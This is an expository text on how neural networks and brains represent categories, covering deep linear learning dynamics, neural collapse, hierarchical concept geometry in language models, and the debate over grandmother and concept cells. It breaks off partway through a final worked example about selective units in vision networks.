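*Neural Categories* doesn't explain how Network 2 could acquire its central unit from unlabelled objects. The designers of the room network and the Hopfield network computed the weights from a formula. Most networks today learn by correcting errors instead. A training algorithm compares the network's prediction with the right answer and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. In *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018) worked out exactly when a simple network of this kind learns each category and how the network represents it.

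### Four living things and seven properties

The network has an input layer with one unit for each item, a hidden layer, and an output layer with one unit for each property. When the canary unit is active, the output units should indicate the canary's properties. The network is linear because each unit only adds up its weighted inputs. Direct connections from items to properties could compute anything this network can, but the hidden layer changes how it learns.

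Saxe and colleagues use a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose as examples. A slightly larger version of their data has seven properties:

| Property | Canary | Salmon | Oak | Rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grows | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Moves | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Has roots | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Flies | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Swims | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Has bark | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Has petals | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Singular value decomposition, a standard method in linear algebra, splits such a table into separate patterns called modes. Each mode has a value for every item, a value for every property and a strength, the singular value s. Multiplying the three together and adding up the modes gives back the original table. Here there are four:

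| Mode | Canary | Salmon | Oak | Rose | Strength s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What all four share | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | √7 ≈ 2.65 |
| Animals against plants | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | √3 ≈ 1.73 |
| Canary against salmon | 0.71 | −0.71 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Oak against rose | 0 | 0 | 0.71 | −0.71 | 1 |

The strengths come from counting shared properties. The canary has three properties, and it shares two of them with the salmon and one with each plant. For the first mode, these counts add to 3 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 7. For animals against plants, subtracting the properties shared with plants gives 3 + 2 − 1 − 1 = 3. For canary against salmon, the sum is 3 − 2 = 1. The singular values are the square roots of these sums.

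### Why the broad distinction comes first

Training starts from small random weights. Let a be the strength that the network has learned so far for a mode whose full strength is s. Saxe and colleagues show that the modes grow independently of each other, each at the rate

τ da/dt = 2a(s − a)

where τ is a unit of time that gets longer as the learning rate gets smaller. The factor a is there because the correction to each layer of weights depends on the weights in the other layer. While both layers are close to zero, the corrections are tiny. They grow along with the weights and shrink again as a approaches s, so learning follows an S-shaped curve:

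a(t) = s e^(2st/τ) / (e^(2st/τ) − 1 + s/a₀)

Here a₀ is the starting value. A mode that starts at a small value ε comes within ε of its full strength after a time of

t = (τ/s) ln(s/ε)

With ε = 0.001, this is 3.0τ for what all four items share, 4.3τ for the distinction between animals and plants, and 6.9τ for each finer distinction.

A shallow network, with direct connections and no hidden layer, learns each mode at the rate τ db/dt = s − b, where b is the strength learned so far. All modes therefore complete the same fraction of their growth in the same time. The table shows the percentage of each mode's full strength that the two networks have learned:

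| Time | Deep: shared by all | Deep: animals against plants | Deep: each finer distinction | Shallow: every mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1τ | 7 | 2 | 1 | 63 |
| 2τ | 94 | 37 | 5 | 86 |
| 3τ | 100 | 95 | 29 | 95 |
| 4τ | 100 | 100 | 75 | 98 |
| 5τ | 100 | 100 | 96 | 99 |

The hidden layer slows the start of learning and then makes the network learn in stages. Between stages, the network makes errors that are not in its training data. At 2.6τ, its output for whether a salmon flies has risen to 0.38, although the correct answer is 0. At full strength, the two broad modes each add 0.25 to this output and the canary–salmon mode subtracts 0.5, but the network learns the canary–salmon mode later. Saxe and colleagues compare this error to young children thinking that worms have bones. The shallow network never makes the error because all three contributions grow together.

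New facts also spread less widely as training goes on. Suppose we add an output unit for "warm-blooded" and teach the network that canaries are warm-blooded, changing only the weights from the hidden layer to that unit. If we do this at 2τ, the unit's output is then 0.94 for salmon and 0.57 for oaks. If we do it after training has finished, the outputs are 0.37 and 0.14. Hinton and colleagues described this kind of generalisation with chimpanzees and onions, but here nobody designed the shared pattern.

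The order in which the network learns distinctions depends on the data. Suppose we add two properties that are +1 for the canary, −1 for the salmon and 0 for the plants. The strength of the canary–salmon mode rises from 1 to √5, or 2.24, while the animal–plant mode stays at 1.73, so the network learns the finer distinction first. Saxe and colleagues suggest that negative similarities of this kind are one reason people often learn middle-level names such as "bird" before "animal" or "robin".

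Some categories are too weak for the network to learn at all. Consider a data set of N_o items and N_f features in which a category of K_o items shares K_f features. Each of these features occurs with probability p in members and q elsewhere. Saxe and colleagues define the category's coherence as

C = (p − q)² / (q(1 − q)) × K_o K_f / √(N_o N_f)

and show that the network doesn't learn the category if C is 1 or less. With 1,000 items, 1,600 features, p = 0.6 and q = 0.2, a category of 40 items and 40 features has a coherence of 1.26 and is learnable. One with 30 of each has a coherence of 0.71 and is not. Three such categories need only three hidden units and 3 × 2,600 = 7,800 weights, compared with 1.6 million for direct connections.

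### Why the category is a direction

At the end of training, the hidden layer for the four living things could look like this:

| Item | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canary | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0 |
| Salmon | 0.81 | 0.66 | −0.71 | 0 |
| Oak | 0.81 | −0.66 | 0 | 0.71 |
| Rose | 0.81 | −0.66 | 0 | −0.71 |

Each unit matches one mode, and unit 2 separates animals from plants. This is one of infinitely many arrangements that produce the same output. If R is any rotation, replacing the first layer of weights W¹ with RW¹ and the second layer W² with W²R⁻¹ leaves the output W²W¹x unchanged, because the rotations cancel. The size of the weights also stays the same, so training does not favor any one arrangement. The animal category is always a direction in the hidden layer, but that direction would line up with a single unit only by coincidence.

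For example, rotating units 2 and 3 by 45 degrees produces a unit that looks like a canary detector, with activations of 0.97 for the canary, −0.03 for the salmon and −0.47 for each plant. If we delete this unit, the output for whether an item moves falls from 1 to 0.48 for the canary, stays at about 1 for the salmon, and rises from 0 to 0.25 for each plant. If we delete the animal–plant direction instead, that output becomes 0.5 for all four items, but the network still distinguishes the canary from the salmon as well as before.

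A rotation preserves the similarities between items. Saxe and colleagues trained pairs of networks from different random weights. With small initial weights, the individual units responded differently in the two networks, but the similarities between items were nearly identical. With large initial weights, the similarities differed too, although both networks gave the same answers. A category's geometry can therefore depend on the initial weights as well as on the data.

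The argument doesn't hold for layers that apply a nonlinear function to each unit, and researchers have found many selective units in trained networks with such layers.

### What labels add

The designer of an image classifier gives it one output unit for each class. Each of these units is a concept node, connected to all the units of the last hidden layer. Training determines how the classes are arranged in that hidden layer.

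Labels alone don't indicate which items are similar. If the only outputs in the four-item example were the items' names, each item would have one property, shared with no other item. All four singular values would then be 1, and a deep network would learn every distinction in 6.9τ. It would represent the canary as equally far from the salmon and the oak.

In real classifiers, long training can produce a similar arrangement. Papyan, Han and Donoho described it in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (2020), which examined networks that continued training after they had stopped misclassifying any training images. Neural collapse, as they called it, has four parts:

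- The last hidden layer's activity for all training images of a class shrinks towards a single point, the class mean.
- The class means become equally far from their common centre and equally far from each other.
- The weights into each output unit line up with the mean of its class.
- The network assigns each image to the class with the nearest mean.

Class means arranged in this way form the corners of a simplex, which is a triangle for three classes and a tetrahedron for four. The K means add up to zero when measured from their centre. If each has length 1 and every pair has the same cosine c, the squared length of their sum is K + K(K − 1)c. This must equal zero, so c = −1/(K − 1), which gives an angle between means of about 109 degrees for four classes and 96 degrees for ten. The simplex needs K − 1 dimensions, so it can't fit in a hidden layer with fewer than K − 1 units. It can have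 any orientation in the layer, so a collapsed class corresponds to a direction in the last hidden layer rather than to a particular unit, although it has its own unit in the output layer.

Collapse on the training images doesn't guarantee that new images collapse too. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) confirmed the original finding but showed that an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10 did not collapse on test photographs, so the single point for "dog" partly reflects which dog images the network was trained on.

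### When classes collapse

Mathematicians have proved that neural collapse is the best possible solution in some settings. *Neural Collapse Dynamics* (2026) cites one such proof for deep networks with regularisation, including transformers, the type of network behind language models. Another proof covers wide networks trained with weight decay, which pulls every weight towards zero.

Whether ordinary training reaches that solution depends on the optimiser, the rule that turns errors into weight changes. Zhao, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizer choice matters for the emergence of Neural Collapse*, ran more than 3,900 training runs with two types of image classifier, three data sets and six optimisers. They found that networks needed weight decay to collapse within a realistic training time, and that how the optimiser applied it mattered too. Plain gradient descent (SGD) and Adam, which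 adjusts the step size for each weight, produced collapse. AdamW, a variant of Adam that is the usual choice for language models, did not. One type of classifier, trained on pictures of clothing, ended with these scores, where lower means closer to collapse:

| Optimiser | Spread within classes | Departure from a simplex | Mismatch of weights and class means | Sum of output weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
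| SGD | 0.05 | 0.29 | 0.35 | 0.0002 |
| Adam | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.34 |
| AdamW | 0.20 | 0.54 | 0.78 | 5.33 |

With AdamW, the spread within classes still fell by 97 per cent from its initial value, but the classes did not form the regular simplex.

The last column helps explain the difference. In a fully collapsed network, each hidden unit's weights to the output units must sum to zero. The usual training error for classifiers never changes this sum, because raising the weights for the correct class lowers the others by the same total. With SGD, only weight decay changes the sum, shrinking it exponentially.

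Adam and AdamW rescale each correction separately, so the corrections may no longer add up to zero. The simplest version of such an optimiser uses only the sign of each correction. Corrections of −0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 add up to zero, but their signs, −1, +1 and +1, add up to 1. Adam includes weight decay in the correction before rescaling it, while AdamW applies the decay separately afterwards. Zhao and colleagues studied sign-only versions of both in a simplified model. They proved that the sum eventually shrinks to zero with Adam's method if the learning rate falls to zero, but not with AdamW's.

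### Next words as overlapping labels

A language model is also a classifier, with a class for every word or word fragment that could come next. But more than one class can be correct for the same context. Many words can follow "The organism that has green leaves is", and nearly all of them name plants. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, describe this with a table that has a row for each word, a column for each context, and a 1 wherever the word follows the context in the training text. It works like the table of living things, with contexts in place of properties.

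They decomposed the table for a small set of such sentences into modes. The strongest mode separated plants from animals, and the next separated mammals from other animals. In their analysis, the model learns strong modes first, and its internal vectors again follow the modes only up to a rotation. They also found that defining a meaningful category often takes more than one mode. In their example, a negative value on one mode means "animal", negative values on two modes mean "mammal", and negative values on three mean "feline".

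The analysis assumes that the model can give each context any vector and has at least as many dimensions as there are words. GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model, has 768 dimensions for about 50,000 words and word fragments, so it can't represent every mode separately. Some concepts may also need several dimensions, as *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) points out in a review that links this work to neural collapse and to Saxe's theory.

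### The geometry of "animal" and "mammal"

A language model scores each possible next word by multiplying its vector for the current context by an output vector for that word. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2025) reason that adding a vector for "animal" to the context vector should make animal words more likely without changing which animal is most likely. The "animal" vector must therefore have the same product with the output vector of every animal word.

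In a hierarchy of concepts, changing "animal" to "mammal" shouldn't affect whether the word is an animal, so the vector for "mammal" minus the vector for "animal" must be perpendicular to the vector for "animal". Alternatives such as mammal, bird, reptile and fish form the corners of a simplex. Park and colleagues found the predicted pattern in Google's Gemma model when they tested 957 concepts from WordNet, a database that records which things are kinds of other things.

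The four-item network has the same geometry. The average of its canary and salmon vectors is (0.81, 0.66, 0, 0). Subtracting this average from the canary vector gives (0, 0, 0.71, 0), which is perpendicular to the average.

But the test may be too easy to pass. Two critical posts, *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models* and *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, report that the same right angles and polytopes appear almost everywhere, even for categories that make no sense. A simple case shows how this can happen. Take 100 unrelated words whose vectors have length 1 and are all perpendicular to each other. Let the "parent" vector be the average of all 100 and the "child" vector the average of any ten of them. The product of child and parent is 1/100, and so is the product of the parent with itself. The child minus the parent is therefore exactly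 perpendicular to the parent, whichever ten words we choose. If the parent consists of 100 other words instead, the cosine is −0.30, so a comparison with randomly assigned parents would make the nonsense category look real. (Park and colleagues estimate their vectors in a more elaborate way than by averaging.)

Simplices are also weak evidence, because any three points not in a line form a triangle. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) found that groups of related languages form triangles and tetrahedra in several newer models. It also found that the distances within each group reflected how similar the languages are, which is more informative.

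### A hierarchy from word counts

Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, propose a simpler source for the geometry. They measured how much more often two words occur near each other than their separate frequencies would suggest. On average, this measure falls to about 29 per cent of its previous value with each additional step between the words in the WordNet hierarchy. For example, "tree" and "plant" occur together more often than "tree" and "organism".

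They proved that this decline is enough to produce a hierarchy of directions. Consider a small tree with "organism" at the top, "plant" and "animal" below it, and "flower", "tree", "bird" and "fish" at the bottom. Their fitted curve gives a strength of about 3.5 for the pattern shared by all seven words, 2.7 for the pattern that separates plants from animals, and 1.8 for each of the patterns that separate flower from tree and bird from fish. The patterns have the same order of strength as in the table of living things, although the data contain only pairs of words.

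Nava and Wyart tested the prediction on sets of 15 words from WordNet, with up to 5,000 sets for each top word. They used Gemma's output vectors and vectors from word2vec, an older method that learns word vectors from co-occurrence. In both, the main directions matched the predicted ones much better than with shuffled words. This is a stronger test than checking for a right angle between parent and child, because unrelated words would not divide into branches in the predicted order. Vectors computed from the fitted curve alone also reproduced the near-right angles that Park and colleagues found.

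Gemma can therefore have this geometry without a special mechanism for hierarchies. It could still use the geometry, but co-occurrence can't show whether it does. Nava and Wyart also left out words with several meanings, and their proof covers word2vec but not language model training.

### Verb classes before single verbs

If broad patterns are stronger than narrow ones in ordinary text, a language model should learn what a group of words has in common before it learns what distinguishes each word. *Humans and transformer LMs* (Jian and Manning, 2026) tested this on 450 copies of GPT-2 small saved during a 400,000-step training run.

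Jian and Manning compared verbs that take the same preposition but different kinds of noun. After "gave the money to the", the next word is usually a recipient, such as "public", while after "went to the" it is usually a place, such as "airport". They used 35 verbs of giving, 36 verbs of motion and nearly 3,800 sentences in total. For each pair of verbs, they measured how much the model's predictions for the next word differed. If the model learned verb by verb, its predictions for two verbs of giving should start to differ before the two classes separated.

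Verbs of giving and verbs of motion separated into classes first, about 50 steps before verbs within a class began to differ. The difference between the two classes peaked around step 3,000, while verbs within a class continued to diverge until the end of training. In a second comparison, between verbs like "speak with" and verbs like "spray with", differences between and within classes appeared at the same time. A method that counted which words occurred near each verb showed the opposite order for verbs of giving: differences between individual verbs appeared first, and a clear class formed only after more data.

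The model began to separate verbs that need an object from verbs that don't in the first 100 steps. The verb classes came after step 100, and relative clauses such as "the person that they sold the land to" came after step 1,000. This order was the same in three training runs, but Jian and Manning caution that it may reflect how common each construction is rather than how abstract it is. Their main result is also modest, since the lead was only 50 steps and appeared in only one of the two pairs of classes.

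### Inside the model, categories can appear earlier

Jian and Manning measured predictions, but a model can contain information that its predictions don't yet reflect. It also has to learn its output vectors, as He, Shen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning to Read Out*. They studied Pythia, a family of language models with public copies from throughout training. By step 512, a linear probe on the 6.9-billion-parameter model could tell almost perfectly whether the subject of a sentence was singular or plural, but the model's own choice between verb forms such as "is" and "are" was still at chance.

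In the smallest Pythia model they studied, the researchers also looked for 35 broad WordNet categories, such as nouns for animals, in the output vectors themselves. A probe's typical accuracy rose from 50 per cent before training to 87 per cent at the end, and probes could read all 35 categories by step 1,000 of 143,000. Word frequency, word length and similar properties couldn't explain the result.

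To test whether the output vectors control the timing, the researchers trained small models that differed only in how fast those vectors learned. Faster learning made the vectors develop earlier and closed the gap between probe and predictions sooner, but the final error was almost the same. When a category appears in a model's predictions therefore depends partly on a training setting. This affects Jian and Manning's comparison of classes with single verbs less than it affects their dates, because classes and verbs go through the same output vectors at the same step. The comparison could still be affected if the vectors come to express broad differences before fine ones.

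The same study described the final output vectors of a Pythia model as combinations of directions from a learned list, then used those directions to read the model's hidden activity at training step 1,000. Removing eight of the directions lowered accuracy on singular and plural verbs from 90 per cent to 49 per cent, which is chance level. Removing eight similar directions chosen at random left accuracy at 93 per cent. In this model, a small set of directions represents the category, rather than any single unit.

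Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, looked for an even earlier sign that a category is forming. At 19 points in the training of two Pythia models, they trained probes for 12 concepts, including parts of speech and broad noun categories. They then measured how strongly the model's prediction error depended on activity along each probe's directions, compared with the directions of probes trained on random labels. For 11 of the 12 concepts in the smaller model and nine in the larger one, this dependence first peaked before the probe's accuracy improved fastest. For some concepts it rose again much later, so a category that a probe can detect early may still be changing.

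### What artificial grammars leave open

In an invented language, researchers can control how much evidence the text contains for each category, which they can't do with ordinary text. Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026), in *Developmental approach reveals the statistical learning of neural language models*, trained a small transformer on strings of invented words with the basic order M-N-P-Q. Each letter stands for a category of words. Categories N, P and Q have two subcategories each, and the subcategories of P and Q divide again. A word's subcategory determines which words may follow it.

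The researchers saved the model every 1,000 steps and looked at how its word vectors clustered. P and Q words formed separate groups by step 24,000, the first subcategories appeared by step 69,000 and the smallest ones by step 134,000. Until then, the model overgeneralised, much as the four-item network did when it predicted, to some degree, that salmon can fly.

This result agrees with the deep linear theory and with the verb classes in GPT-2, but the grammar's design favours it. The N word and the P word each indicate which of the larger subcategories will follow, but only the P word indicates which of the smallest Q subcategories comes next, so there is more evidence for the broader distinctions. A grammar with stronger evidence for narrow categories would better test whether transformers are biased towards abstraction or just learn the strongest pattern first. The linear theory predicts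 that transformers trained on such a grammar would learn the narrow categories first.

Small models can also lose what they have learned if they train too long on too little data. In *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models* (2026), the same three researchers used a language in which any M word could precede any N word and any P word could precede any Q word. They gave the models artificial word vectors from the empty space between the M words and the P words. After a few hundred steps, the models predicted N words from vectors near the M words and Q words from vectors near the P words, so they had learned the categories as continuous regions and not just as lists of words.

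The smallest model kept these regions throughout its 5,000 training steps. In the largest model, they had begun to break down by step 76,000, and later even a vector at the exact centre of the M words no longer led to N words. The model had memorised particular combinations from a training set of only 8,000 strings. Long training on labelled images can collapse a class into one point, but here, without labels, it destroyed the category. Large language models are trained on most of their text only once or a few times, so it is unclear whether their categories ever break down in this way.

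Evidence from larger models suggests that at least the order of learning is consistent across networks. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) tracked when models from four families, with 410 million to 13 billion parameters, reached fixed levels of accuracy on a range of tasks. The order had an average correlation of 0.81 across 45 pairs of models, and models usually learned tasks that combined several skills after the skills themselves. The study tested tasks rather than categories, though, and nobody has yet repeated the comparison of verb classes with single verbs in models of that size.

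## Single units that respond to one category

Researchers have found units that respond strongly to one category and hardly at all to others, in brains and in artificial networks with nonlinear layers. In 1969, the neuroscientist Charles Gross and his colleagues described an early example, a neuron in a macaque's temporal lobe that responded to images of hands. *Why do some neurons in cortex respond to information* (Bowers, Vankov and colleagues, 2015) reports that Gross later recalled being nervous about calling it a "hand cell".

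The extreme case is a grandmother cell, an undesigned concept node in the form of a neuron that represents one's grandmother and nothing else. The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers argued in 2009 that the evidence from single neurons makes such cells plausible. Plaut and McClelland replied a year later that a neuron can respond selectively without being a local representation.

### What counts as a local code

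Bowers holds that a neuron can respond to several things while "coding for" only one, and that the important question is whether it codes for more than one. Plaut and McClelland object that he never defines "codes for". They suspect he means the place where knowledge is stored, which depends on the connections between neurons, whereas his evidence is recordings of neural activity.

Mike Page, another defender of local codes, defines them by unit activity. In *Localist models are compatible with information measures* (2017), he calls a model of face recognition local if every familiar face has at least one unit that reaches its maximum activation for that face. The unit may respond more weakly to other faces. Several units may also represent the same face, so the model may still recognize it after losing one of them.

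Under this definition, a local code can look distributed. In 1996, Abbott, Rolls and Tovee recorded from 14 monkey neurons that responded to faces. They estimated that N such neurons could distinguish about 3 × 2^(0.4N) faces with 50 per cent accuracy, or 48 faces for 10 neurons and 768 for 20. They concluded that the code was distributed, because with one neuron per face, the number of faces would grow only in proportion to the number of neurons.

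Page replies that a cell coding for his great-aunt would respond fairly strongly to his grandmother, who looked similar, and hardly at all to the wrestler Giant Haystacks. The cell would therefore help to distinguish his grandmother from the wrestler, although it codes for neither. He simulated a local face-recognition network and found the same pattern as in the monkeys, so exponential growth can't settle the dispute. But his definition makes a local code hard to refute, because a neuron that responds weakly to 20 faces may respond maximally to a face that nobody tested.

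Plaut and McClelland's main objection to local theories is that nobody has said which things get a unit. A person sees a particular piece of toast only once, so they must recognise it from experience with other toast. A local theory could have one unit for toast in general, but people also distinguish kinds of bread and degrees of toasting, and no matter how many units the theory adds, some distinction that matters will be missing. If it instead stores every piece of toast separately, recognising the next piece depends on many units together, so the knowledge is no longer local. This is a good argument against a theory that uses only local units, but a brain could still have a unit for toast along with distributed patterns for the details.

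Distributed theories don't require unselective neurons either. Plaut and McClelland distinguish between how many neurons respond to one thing and how unrelated the things are that one neuron responds to. In their account, networks tend to develop sparse activity, with few units active at a time, when similar inputs need very different outputs, as when similar faces have different names. A neuron that rarely fires is therefore compatible with both distributed theories and theories of dedicated concept nodes.

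### Neurons that respond to one person

The best-known evidence comes from people with epilepsy who had electrodes implanted in their brains to locate the source of their seizures. In 2005, Rodrigo Quian Quiroga and his colleagues reported a neuron that responded to photographs of the actor Jennifer Aniston. Researchers now use the term "concept cells" for neurons in the medial temporal lobe, deep in the brain, that respond to different pictures of a particular person or object and to its written or spoken name.

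*Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep* (Niediek, Reber and colleagues, 2026) presents the newest recordings, from 1,415 units in 17 patients. Of these units, 756 were single neurons, and the rest were signals that may combine several neurons. In total, 339 units responded to at least one picture, and 314 of those responded to exactly one. Only 86 of the 314 also responded to the written name of what the picture showed. In the hippocampus and amygdala, these concept cells fired more when patients recalled the cell's preferred person or object from a story, before its picture appeared.

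A response to exactly one picture is weaker evidence than it sounds, because few pictures were tested. The screening that selected pictures used at most 150, and each story used at most 12. Collins and Jin, in *Grandmother cells and the storage capacity of the human brain*, illustrate the problem with a model of memory by Hopfield. In the model, each person has 50 properties with 20 possible values each, and every value of every property has its own unit. Each unit therefore responds to about 5 per cent of people, and none represents a particular person. But in a test with ten random people, 79 per cent of the units that respond at all will respond to exactly one person. With 100 people, 3 per cent will.

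In Niediek and colleagues' recordings, 93 per cent of the neurons that responded to any picture responded to only one. If each neuron responded to 1 per cent of all things, the figure in a test with 12 pictures would be about 95 per cent. The comparison is rough, because the researchers had chosen pictures that already excited some of the neurons. If a person can recognise 10,000 things, a neuron that responds to 1 per cent of them would respond to 100.

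Plaut and McClelland cite a similar estimate by Quian Quiroga's group, that each neuron in this region responds to 50 to 150 objects. On that estimate, each familiar object would activate about two neurons in every thousand, or some two million in all. Bowers replies that the 50 to 150 stimuli might all be pictures of one person. Plaut and McClelland answer that the underlying analysis counted distinct things and found that a neuron responds to 0.2 to 1 per cent of them. If each neuron responded to only one thing, that thing would make up at least 0.2 per cent of the total, so there could be at most 1/0.002 = 500 distinct things, far fewer than people recognise.

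Collins and Jin think the estimate wrongly treats all the neurons as one population. They fitted the 2005 data with two. In their fit, less than 5 per cent of the detected cells belonged to a population with a distributed code, and the rest responded so rarely that they could code for 100,000 categories or more. This assumes that there are also silent neurons, perhaps 30 times as many as the reported ones. Much of their argument therefore depends on cells that nobody has seen respond. They also accept that grandmother cells would need a distributed code as their input, because a hundred two-valued units can represent 2¹⁰⁰ different inputs and no brain could have a cell for each.

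A cell that seems to stand for a person might instead stand for a particular memory that includes the person. *Lack of context modulation in human single neuron responses* (Rey, Panagiotaropoulos and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 737 units in nine patients. The patients learned two stories about the same person in different settings, or in a few cases two stories about the same place. Of the 33 units that responded to one person or place, only one responded differently to the two stories. A classifier using the activity of all recorded units identified the person or place 84 per cent of the time, but the story only 46 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. These cells therefore represented the person or place rather than the story, at least for short stories that patients had just learned.

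A concept cell can still respond to more than one person. Arruda and Quian Quiroga (2026), in *Concept Cells and the Neural Bases of Human Memory*, describe a cell that responded to photographs of the actor Mr. T and to his written name. It also responded to Dolph Lundgren but not to Sylvester Stallone, although all three appeared in the *Rocky* films. They interpret this as an association from the patient's own experience, and suggest that a neuron for one person may start responding to another after someone meets both at the same event. *The Value of Failure in Science* points out that Quian Quiroga does not regard concept cells as grandmother cells in the original sense.

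On a rival account, some of these cells respond to visual features that several faces share. Arruda and Quian Quiroga object that the study behind this account showed each picture only once and used a weak criterion for a response. They add that the neurons responded after 438 milliseconds, which is late for visual perception. Responses to written names are better evidence against the rival account, because a name looks nothing like a face. But in Niediek and colleagues' data, 228 of the 314 selective units did not also respond to the name, so a visual explanation remains possible for those units.

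### Holding several words at once

Recordings can't show why a brain would develop selective neurons, but researchers can change an artificial network's task and count the selective units that result. Bowers and colleagues suspected that selective neurons develop because short-term memory has to hold several things at once.

Suppose that four units represent words as patterns, with "cat" as 1100, "dog" as 0011, "fox" as 1010 and "hen" as 0101. Activating "cat" and "dog" together gives 1111, as does activating "fox" and "hen", so nobody could tell from the combined pattern which pair was active. This problem is called the superposition catastrophe, where "superposition" means that patterns are active at the same time, not that a layer stores more features than it has units. If each word had its own unit, the two pairs would activate different units and the ambiguity would disappear.

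To test the idea, Bowers and colleagues trained a network to repeat lists of invented words. Each word combined one of ten opening consonants, one of ten vowels and one of ten closing consonants, giving 1,000 possible words. The network had 30 input units and 30 output units for these letters, one more of each to mark the end of a list, and 200 hidden units connected to one another. The lists had up to nine words, and training stopped when the network recalled half of all six-word lists. Two other versions of the network learned the same words one at a time.

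They measured a hidden unit's selectivity for a letter as its lowest activation for any word with the letter minus its highest activation for any word without it. This is much stricter than comparing averages, since a single exception can ruin the score. A unit with a score above zero responds more to every word with the letter than to any other word. The table shows how many units scored at least 0.5:

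| Training | Vocabulary | Recall of untrained words | Selective units |
|---|---|---|---|
| One word at a time | 30 words | 81% | 0 |
| One word at a time | 300 words | 100% | 0 |
| Lists | 30 words | Almost none | 0 |
| Lists | 300 words | Nearly as good as trained words | 14 |

Each of the 14 units represented a different letter. With a threshold of 0.1, 33 units represented 23 letters. In five repetitions of the experiment, selective units again appeared only in the last condition, with an average of 12.4 units above 0.5.

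Bowers and colleagues explain the results by how the network handles blends. With a vocabulary of 30 words, it can usually infer which familiar words produced a blend, but this bias towards familiar words makes it fail on new ones. With 300 words, too many combinations fit a blend for this to work, so the network develops letter units, which also let it recall new words. The network generalised on lists only when it had local units for letters, although Hinton and colleagues had presented generalisation as a strength of distributed patterns.

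An average word still activated 14 per cent of the hidden units (about 28) above 0.5, so the network was not sparse. The letter units also can't store a list by themselves. If the units for *b*, *c*, *a*, *e*, *n* and *p* are active, the words could be "ban" and "cep" or "can" and "bep". Other units, or differences in how active the letter units are, must encode the order.

Selective units were slow to develop. Training on lists took 15 million trials with the large vocabulary and 3 million with the small one, while the networks that learned single words recalled them all after 20,000 to 30,000. To check whether the long training had produced the letter units, the researchers made the single-word task harder by reducing the number of hidden units to 100, 50, 25 and finally 10. The smallest network needed 10 million trials, but none of the four networks developed a unit with selectivity above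 0.5.

This check is weaker than it looks, because a network with 10 or 25 hidden units has too few units to give each of 30 letters its own, and the two larger networks needed at most 200,000 trials. The group's earlier simulations in *Neural networks learn highly selective representations* (2014) provide better support, because the number of local units increased with the number of words the network had to hold at once.

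### When feed-forward networks develop selective units

If short-term memory were the only reason for selective units, a network that handles one input at a time should have none. Vankov and Bowers (2017), in *Do arbitrary input-output mappings in parallel distributed processing networks require localist coding?*, looked for selective units in networks with one hidden layer. They first trained the networks to associate random patterns over 500 input units with random patterns over 50 output units. They ran 36 conditions ten times each, varying the number of patterns, input density and hidden layer size. No hidden unit in any condition had a selectivity above 0.3. The same was true when ten similar patterns shared each output.

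Vankov and Bowers then used 400 photographs of 40 people, with 1,665 pixels each, and a hidden layer of 500 units. When every photograph had its own output pattern, no selective units developed. When all ten photographs of a person had the same output pattern, the network developed an average of six units that each responded to one person. They could not explain why this condition produced selective units and the others did not.

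*When and where do feed-forward neural networks learn localist representations?* (Gale, Martin and Bowers, 2018) offers a possible reason. Gale and colleagues designed ten classes of patterns over 500 inputs. All members of a class shared a block of 50 active inputs, and the other inputs were random. The average network developed about 18 hidden units that each separated one class completely from all others. When they randomly switched off inputs in the shared block, the number of these units fell, reaching zero when about 40 per cent were off. Selective units therefore depended on a feature that all members of a class shared. Photographs of one person also share features, but the earlier random patterns had no such block. The two studies' counts are not directly comparable because Gale and colleagues accepted any selectivity above 0.05.

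The number of selective hidden units also depended on the output layer. The 18 units appeared when each class had a distributed output pattern. Very few developed when each class had its own output unit, apparently because those ten output units already served as concept nodes.

Dropout had the opposite effect. This training technique temporarily switches off a random share of the hidden units so that the network doesn't rely too much on any of them. With 20 or 50 per cent dropout, the usual range, the average number of selective units hardly changed, at 16 and 21. It rose to 35 with 70 per cent dropout and to 74 with 90 per cent. Gale and colleagues suggest that copies of a local unit protect against noise. With 20 per cent dropout, a distributed pattern always loses about a fifth of its units, whereas a single local unit survives 80 per cent of the time, and at least one of three copies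 survives 99 per cent of the time.

### Detectors in vision networks

Image classifiers sort images into classes whose members share features, but they also have a separate output unit for each class, so we can't clearly predict from the small networks how they will represent categories. In 2015, Zhou and colleagues reported many "object detectors" in the hidden layers of two such classifiers. For each unit, they took the 60 images that activated it most strongly and asked people what the images had in common. They counted the unit as a detector if more than 75 per cent of the images showed the same thing. For one unit, 84 per cent showed lamps.

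Network Dissection, which Bau and colleagues introduced in 2017, automated the search for these units. It used 60,000 images in which people had marked the exact location of objects, parts, materials, textures and colours. For each unit, the method compares the region where the unit is active with the region that a concept occupies. The score is the area the two regions share divided by the total area they cover, and a unit counts as a detector if its score is above 0.04. This threshold is low enough that a unit can count as a lamp detector even if its active region and the lamps each cover 100 pixels and overlap in only ten, which gives a score of 10/190, or 0.053.

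Neither method asks how many members of the category a unit misses. Suppose that an invented unit sees 10,000 photographs, of which 100 show butterflies:

| | Butterflies | Other photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Unit strongly active | 9 | 1 |
| Unit not strongly active | 91 | 9,899 |

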